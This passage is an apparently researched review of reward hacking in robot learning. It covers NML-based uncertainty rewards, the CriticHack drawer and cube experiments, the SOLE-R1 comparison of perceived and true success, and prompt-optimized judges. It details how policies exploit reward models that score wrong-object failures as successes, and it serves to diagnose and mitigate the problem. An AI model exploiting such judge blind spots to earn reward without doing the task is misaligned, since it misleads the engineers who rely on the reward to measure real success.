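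Disagreement penalties and trust classifiers lower the reward in unfamiliar states, often below the reward for an ordinary failure, while NML keeps it above that level. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores an unfamiliar failure at 99.9%, a known failure at 1% and a real success at 97%. A strict pessimistic reward might score the unfamiliar state at zero, so the policy would have no reason to go there. NML would score it at 50%, which is lower than the success but still much higher than the known failure.

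Scoring unfamiliar states as undecided is less risky if the classifier keeps learning as the policy visits them. If a state's score is too high, the policy wastes some attempts there, but the new data lowers the score. A score that is too low can last indefinitely, because the policy avoids the state and never collects the data that would correct it. Li and colleagues call the ordinary VICE classifier overly pessimistic for this reason.

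But the correction relies on VICE's assumption that every visited state is a failure. If the policy reaches a successful state that looks unlike all the examples, that state's score will also fall from 50% to 10% after eight visits. NML can lead the robot to a new kind of success but can't distinguish it from a failure. A person could identify such successes by answering occasional queries, as in VICE-RAQ.

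Exploration is also riskier on real hardware. Visiting 70% of a simulated maze does no damage, but a robot arm rewarded for reaching every unfamiliar position may hit the table, drop objects or push them out of reach. A pessimistic reward makes the robot slower to discover how to complete the task, but it discourages some of this behavior.

### What a frozen classifier would do

Li and colleagues retrained their classifier after every round and did not test a frozen one, so the effect of freezing it is inferred here from the count formula. If training stopped, N would stop growing. A state absent from the data would then score 50% however often the agent visited it, and the exploration bonus would keep rewarding the agent for staying somewhere unfamiliar.

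In a 100-step episode, suppose known failures score 10%, unfamiliar states 50% and successes 92%. A policy that hides the object after 5 steps and waits earns about 5 × 0.1 + 95 × 0.5 = 48. One that needs 60 steps to finish the task earns about 60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.92 = 43, so hiding earns more. Finishing the task earns more only if the robot can do it within about 53 steps. A slow or unreliable learner could settle on hiding before it learns to finish that quickly.

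A threshold would reverse this. If the reward is 1 above 88% and 0 otherwise, an unfamiliar state at 50% gets no reward, while a success state needs only seven examples to pass, because its probability is then 8/9, or about 89%. A frozen NML classifier with a threshold should therefore behave like a pessimistic detector and, like other pessimistic detectors, give no guidance before the first success. It would still accept a failure that closely resembles the success examples, since NML is uncertain only where the data doesn't determine the label.

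The closest experimental evidence comes from design problems, where an optimizer searches for an input that scores well under a model trained on a fixed dataset. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, used NML to keep the optimizer from exploiting the model's errors. They divided the possible outcomes into 20 or 40 ranges and kept one network for each. During the search, each network trained on the current design labeled with its own range. The design's score was the average outcome under the networks' normalized predictions. The networks never trained on the true outcomes of new designs, so in this respect the method resembles a frozen classifier.

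The first experiment compared NML with an ensemble of 32 networks on a simple curve. Although the networks had different starting weights and resampled data, they gave similar, confident predictions far from the data, even where those predictions were wrong. NML's predictions there varied widely. The second experiment used six design tasks with 16 runs each. The table shows the score of the best of 128 proposed designs on the four tasks where an ensemble was also tested; higher is better.

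| Task | Best in the data | Single model | Ensemble average | NML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 73.9 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 127.0 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.15 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.36 |
| Active molecule | 6.56 | 6.64 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1,362 | 1,051 | 1,877 | 2,130 |

NML did best in all four rows, but the differences for the molecule and the hopping robot were small compared with the variation between runs. Its typical designs were less impressive, with a median molecule score of 5.81 compared with 6.41 for the ensemble. For materials and molecules, the scores treated as true came from another learned model, so part of the large gain for superconductors could reflect that model's errors. The ensemble averaged its members' predictions rather than taking their minimum or penalizing disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show that NML beats a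 pessimistic ensemble.

Fu and Levine call NML conservative, while Li and colleagues use it to encourage exploration. Both descriptions fit because NML gives unfamiliar inputs a score in the middle of the range, which is lower than a good design's score and higher than a known failure's. Fu and Levine started their search from the best designs in the dataset, so moving to unfamiliar designs would usually lower the score. A robot usually starts among failures, so moving to unfamiliar states raises its score.

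They also proved a bound on how far the NML score can be from the score of a model that has seen the true label. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2√(R/2), where R is the regret log(a + b). For a completely unfamiliar state with two possible labels, it is about 1.18. Two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in these states, where a policy is most likely to find false positives.

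### Images, robots and larger models

Li and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. Since then, nobody seems to have published a test of an NML success classifier on camera images, a real robot or a large pretrained model, even in 2025 or 2026. Recent robot systems such as *PAKT* still apply a fixed threshold to an ordinary image classifier.

Some evidence comes from ordinary image recognition tests, in which no policy was searching for errors. Zhou and Levine tested a faster form of NML that summarizes the training data as a probability distribution over the network's weights. On rotated digits and on photographs damaged by blur, noise and similar effects, its confidence matched its accuracy much better than competing methods' did when the changes were severe. On unaltered images it was slightly underconfident. Scoring one photograph with a medium-sized network took 0.37 seconds,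 compared with 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary prediction. Using two labels instead of ten would cut the scoring time to roughly a fifth, which is still dozens of times longer than an ordinary prediction takes.

A large vision-language judge would make both known difficulties worse. Each score would need gradient steps through billions of weights, and a model that flexible could probably fit either label to almost any video. Adapting only a small final layer might solve both problems, but that layer could not use any information that the rest of the model does not encode.

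Researchers have also used NML to choose practice goals. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, direct a simulated robot towards states whose NML scores are close to 50%, preferring those that resemble success. They found that numerical errors sometimes made states near the starting point, or at the edge of the explored area, look uncertain when they weren't. To compensate, they added a term that favors states many time steps away from the start. In a reward, the same errors would encourage a policy to stay where it began. *Diversify & Conquer* (2023) chooses goals with classifiers trained to disagree in unexplored regions, so it sends the policy towards states where they disagree instead of reducing its reward there.

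Work on language models now uses uncertainty as either a penalty or a bonus. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a penalty for it, while *SELAUR* (2026) gives a bonus for it to agents that do household tasks in a text world and shop on a simulated website. On these tasks, rewarding uncertainty worked better than penalizing it. The environment determines whether the tasks are done, so exploration is less likely to find a false positive than it would be with a learned judge.

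*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a bonus to final answers that a model has rarely produced, and one version of it has the same problem that arose with the goal state visited 90 times. When every answer in a batch is correct, the ordinary reward no longer distinguishes between them, and the exploration term dominates training. That term can be negative for frequent answers, so it can make the model less likely to give a correct answer because it has given that answer so often.

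## Confident errors on familiar-looking failures: the CriticHack experiments

Like ensembles and novelty penalties, normalized maximum likelihood does little about failures that look familiar, such as opening the wrong drawer. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model that scores such failures like successes. Real successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, so an engineer watching only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

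### Success and failure rising together

In the main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task. This was judged from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models had no access to.

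Luo and colleagues took a policy trained only on demonstrations and trained it further by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, keeping the reward models frozen. Robometer receives eight video frames and the instruction, and the reward was its success probability at the last frame. RoboReward-8B, a vision-language model fine-tuned on robot data, grades an attempt from 1 (no change towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met), and the reward was its expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the control runs, the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by 54 mm.

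The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

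The published recipe applies a penalty at every time step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and treats the task as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. It did no better than using the success probability alone.

Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training with the true reward, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 13.0. All five Robometer runs raised these failures by at least 9.2 points, while none of the five control runs raised them by more than 4.1. Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. The gap stayed between about 8 and 11 points for every limit from 5 to 50 mm, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 20 mm.

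The policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm without further training. Each row combines 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, and no control policy did so in more than 5.

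A second simulated study started from a different policy, which had already had some training on both reward models. Robometer again raised success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-drawer failures (by 3.8). When attempts from the same starting conditions were compared before and after training, over five runs, 302 that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy mostly learned to open a drawer instead of achieving nothing, and the reward did little to teach it which drawer to open.

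### Why the reward model looked accurate

Robometer passes the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It reached 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The failures consisted of 72 wrong-drawer attempts and 352 others, most of which made little progress. Robometer's ranking accuracy was 0.914 for successes against the other failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. Each comparison involves exactly one failure, so the overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

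(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Wrong-drawer failures have so little weight in the overall accuracy that it barely reflects how well Robometer ranks them. Overall accuracy would have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly. In the second drawer study, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not, with an accuracy of 0.372, but its overall accuracy was still 0.813.

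To find out what Robometer was getting wrong, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores dropped to about 0.01, so Robometer does distinguish between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while those that opened the top one without completing the original task scored 0.60. Robometer's score depends on whether a drawer opened but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, giving 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

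Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward gives high scores to actions on the wrong object. Robometer has the same weakness, but its good overall accuracy makes it easy to miss.

### Which failures grow during training

The formula given at the beginning for the best policy under a penalty for straying from its starting behavior explains why both outcomes grew. When the penalty's weight β is large, so that optimization is weak, it gives a simple rule:

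growth of an outcome = its mean reward − the mean reward of all attempts.

Growth here means the change in the logarithm of the outcome's share per unit of 1/β. A failure's share grows if it scores above the average attempt, even if it scores below success, as in the invented example given with the formula. The figures below are mean scores before training. The mean scores for other failures can be calculated from the rest of the row.

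| Reward model | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | about 0.18 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.72 | 0.79 |

Strong optimization pushes a policy toward whichever outcome gets the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues tested this with a more limited kind of training, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to different movements. In two Robometer runs with one of the learning algorithms, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. An engineer tracking true success would have noticed exploitation in these runs but not in the main experiment.

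The rule was harder to apply to the second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby. The demonstrations showed both cubes, and the starting policy mostly chose between them by position. If a policy stacks the wrong cube more often, those stacks therefore mainly replace stacks of the right cube, so the scores to compare are those for stacking the right cube and stacking the wrong one.

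When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the right cube, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. With the decoy there, stacking it scored 0.67 on average and stacking the right cube scored 0.55. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, an increase Luo and colleagues had predicted before training. Training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, stacking the right cube scored 0.73 and stacking the decoy 0.52, and training with the same reward model eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to 88%, as predicted.

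They also correctly predicted that wrong-cube stacks would not increase when the decoy was in the favored position but was sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacking a blue cube. Because the policy chose positions in much the same way with both decoys, it learned to prefer the right cube's position in either case.

### A check before training

This reasoning gives a test that engineers can run before they start training:

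1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance. It also works with videos of the real robot. Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

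The check depends on identifying which attempts a failure could replace. When the decoy was in the less favored position, wrong-cube stacks scored 0.52, while all attempts averaged 0.34. That comparison would have suggested that wrong-cube stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had studied how the starting policy selects a cube. The right choice may be less obvious on a new task.

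The check also covers only kinds of failure that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. The formula reweights existing behavior, so it can't predict a trick that the policy discovers during training.

### What disagreement and stricter thresholds would do

Luo and colleagues did not train a policy on a combination of Robometer and RoboReward-8B, but their reported averages suggest that a disagreement penalty would not have solved the problem. RoboReward's scores are consistently higher, so the two scales need adjusting before they can be compared. If the average attempt counts as 0 and the average success as 1, wrong-drawer failures score about 0.9 on Robometer and 1.0 on RoboReward. These scores are so close that the penalty would be small.

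With the raw scores, the two averages differ by 0.34 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.31 for successes and about 0.54 for other failures. A penalty based on these differences would therefore reduce the reward most for other failures. Wrong-drawer failures would then score even further above the average attempt, which is the condition for them to become more common. Taking the lower of the two scores would usually mean using Robometer's, which produced the problem on its own.

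This is an inference from averages, and the models might disagree more about individual attempts. But it fits the earlier results on language models, where reward models shared errors that no comparison of their scores could reveal.

Stricter thresholds look no more promising. Of the 20,992 attempts in the second drawer study, the 256 that Robometer scored highest consisted of 156 wrong-drawer failures and 100 successes. Wrong-drawer failures made up 13 of the top 16. Raising the threshold would have increased the share of failures among the rewarded attempts.

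Wrong-drawer failures would probably escape a novelty penalty too, since they already made up 14% of the starting policy's attempts.

Training more gently only delays the effect. In the second drawer study, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after 10 rounds. After 40 rounds, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping early would have avoided some of the failures but given up most of the improvement in success.

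### Classifiers trained on the right failures

Luo and colleagues also trained success classifiers for each task, which they call verifiers. The drawer verifier is a simple classifier that uses image features from the policy's own cameras. They trained it on 384 attempts that the simulator had labeled, 91 of them as successes. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies at various stages of development, including some trained on the original reward model, so the data included the kinds of failure that training on that model produces.

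This verifier scored wrong-drawer failures 0.05 on average, below the overall average of 0.12. The table shows the results, in percentage points, of training on it in the second drawer study.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| True drawer opening, rewarded at each step | +13.3 | −1.6 |

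Multiplying the two scores works much like requiring two detectors to agree. It removed most of the harm caused by Robometer, but including Robometer's score had no measurable benefit over using the verifier alone. The improvement came from the verifier, which had learned about the relevant failure.

The stacking verifier was an ensemble of three small neural networks. Luo and colleagues trained one version on 456 labels and another on 2,536, but reported policy results only for the second. They compared it with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. The policy could again choose among only 24 noise patterns. The decoy was blue. The percentages combine four runs of 64 test attempts each.

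| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32% |
| LIV | 6% |
| Three-member ensemble | 88% |
| LIV × ensemble | 88% |

With LIV alone, 69% of attempts ended with the wrong cube on the block. The ensemble clearly fixed this, but the experiment doesn't show that having three members helped, because it doesn't include a single network trained on the same labels. It also doesn't show how much worse the ensemble would have been with 456 labels. The larger set has half as many labels as a full training run has attempts, so labeling by hand would be a lot of work.

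### Removing the evidence that misleads the model

In simulation, the error can be corrected without any labels. Robometer rewards the robot for moving an object that the instruction doesn't mention, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the video. After each attempt, their program restored the saved simulator states, returned every unnamed object to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, for example, the new frames showed it closed. Robometer then scored these frames with the original instruction.

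The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Successes still scored 0.61. Training on this reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same results as training on the true drawer opening. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often.

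The improvement was larger in the stacking placement where wrong-cube stacks had risen to 69%. Those stacks disappeared in all three runs, and successes rose from 24 to between 102 and 106 of 128 attempts. When the program re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, between 47 and 91 attempts ended with the wrong cube stacked, so re-rendering alone did not cause the improvement.

Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, but success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Strict detectors usually withhold some correct rewards. This rule withheld nearly all of them, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer.

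Re-rendering the scene requires a simulator during training, though the finished policy can run on a real robot. It also corrects only errors caused by unnamed objects. A robot that leaves the correct drawer half open could still earn a false reward, and a task that requires moving an obstacle out of the way might become impossible to recognize as done.

### Perceived and true success with other judges

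*SOLE-R1* compares a policy's perceived success, as estimated by a reward model, with its true success across 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Every policy began with random actions and learned only from a model's estimates of progress. Perceived success is the highest progress the model predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the same average for the actual reward. High perceived success with low true success means the policy has exploited the model, while low values of both suggest that the reward gave the policy too little guidance.

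Policies trained on the 8-billion-parameter SOLE-R1 model reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Google's Gemini models. Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success outside one of the simulators. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Policies trained on GPT-5 or Gemini mostly failed by exploiting the reward, while those trained on SOLE-R1 mostly failed for lack of guidance. The table leaves out unclassified failures.

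| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 model | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model perceived a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Model relied on signs that merely resemble success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Model missed a contact or other brief change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| View left the object's state unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |

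Many of the false successes involved a blocked view, such as when the model mistook a hidden object for a lifted one. The second row is closer to the wrong-drawer problem because it includes cases like a gripper near a handle it hasn't pulled, and the four models differ much less there. But the figures are shares of each model's failures, and the SOLE-R1 model had fewer failures overall. When it made this kind of error, it also tended to predict moderate progress instead of full success.

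Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found reward exploitation with a different judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose only output was whether the task was done. In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

They then had a second vision-language model rewrite the judge's instruction up to 100 times per run, keeping each change that improved the judge's answers on three successful demonstrations. They cut the demonstrations into clips ending at different moments and counted those ending before the task was complete as failures. The score for an instruction was the share of failures the judge rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes it accepted, so avoiding false positives had a hundred times as much weight as accepting successes.

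| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes accepted before | Successes accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Round nut on peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Square nut on peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The round nut results show that a low false-positive rate guarantees little. The judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips and a smaller share of the finished ones, so a policy had more to gain from finding the judge's errors than from doing the task.

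New instructions improved policy learning in most of the simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the zeros in the table come from the same clips that the procedure used to choose the instructions. Every failure in those clips was a successful attempt that was not yet finished. The clips contained no attempts with the wrong object.

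### Better negatives and larger models

These errors may come from gaps in the training data, in which case better negative examples could remove them. *SOLE-R1* provides some evidence for this. It creates failed attempts by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations, with roughly equal numbers of failures at each stage, such as approaching, touching and lifting an object. Policies exploited the reward much more often when training left out these failed attempts and kept only successful videos with some sections played backwards. Removing general training data about spatial relations and changes between images had a similar effect.

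A model trained on those failures learns to tell almost finishing from finishing, which may not help it tell one drawer from another. But the model does seem to have learned something about object identity. It reliably distinguished correct from incorrect grasps and placements in another policy's attempts, including with objects it had not seen in training. When its developers used it to steer that kind of policy towards one of several goals allowed by an ambiguous instruction, success rose from 2% to a median of 12%.

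The drawer verifier is more direct evidence, since a few hundred labeled attempts were enough to push wrong-drawer failures below the average score, but it handles only one task. Luo and colleagues recommend training general reward models on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene, but they leave open whether such a model would handle unseen objects and instructions.

This evidence provides weaker support for using larger models. The SOLE-R1 model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which its developers describe as much larger, so suitable training data appears to matter more than size. The 27-billion-parameter judge's failure to detect low hovers in the tray task also suggests this. However, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro both date from 2025, and newer general models may recognize objects more reliably.

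Better instructions can also make a judge more accurate for reasons that have little to do with the task. One of the instructions that Gumbsch and colleagues obtained for closing a box is to accept the attempt if the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top. It doesn't mention the lid. Policies trained with it still reached about the same success rate as those trained with other optimized instructions, so the judge's verdicts must have matched real success well enough in the states those policies visited. But the instruction's wording would let a policy earn the reward with the box still open.
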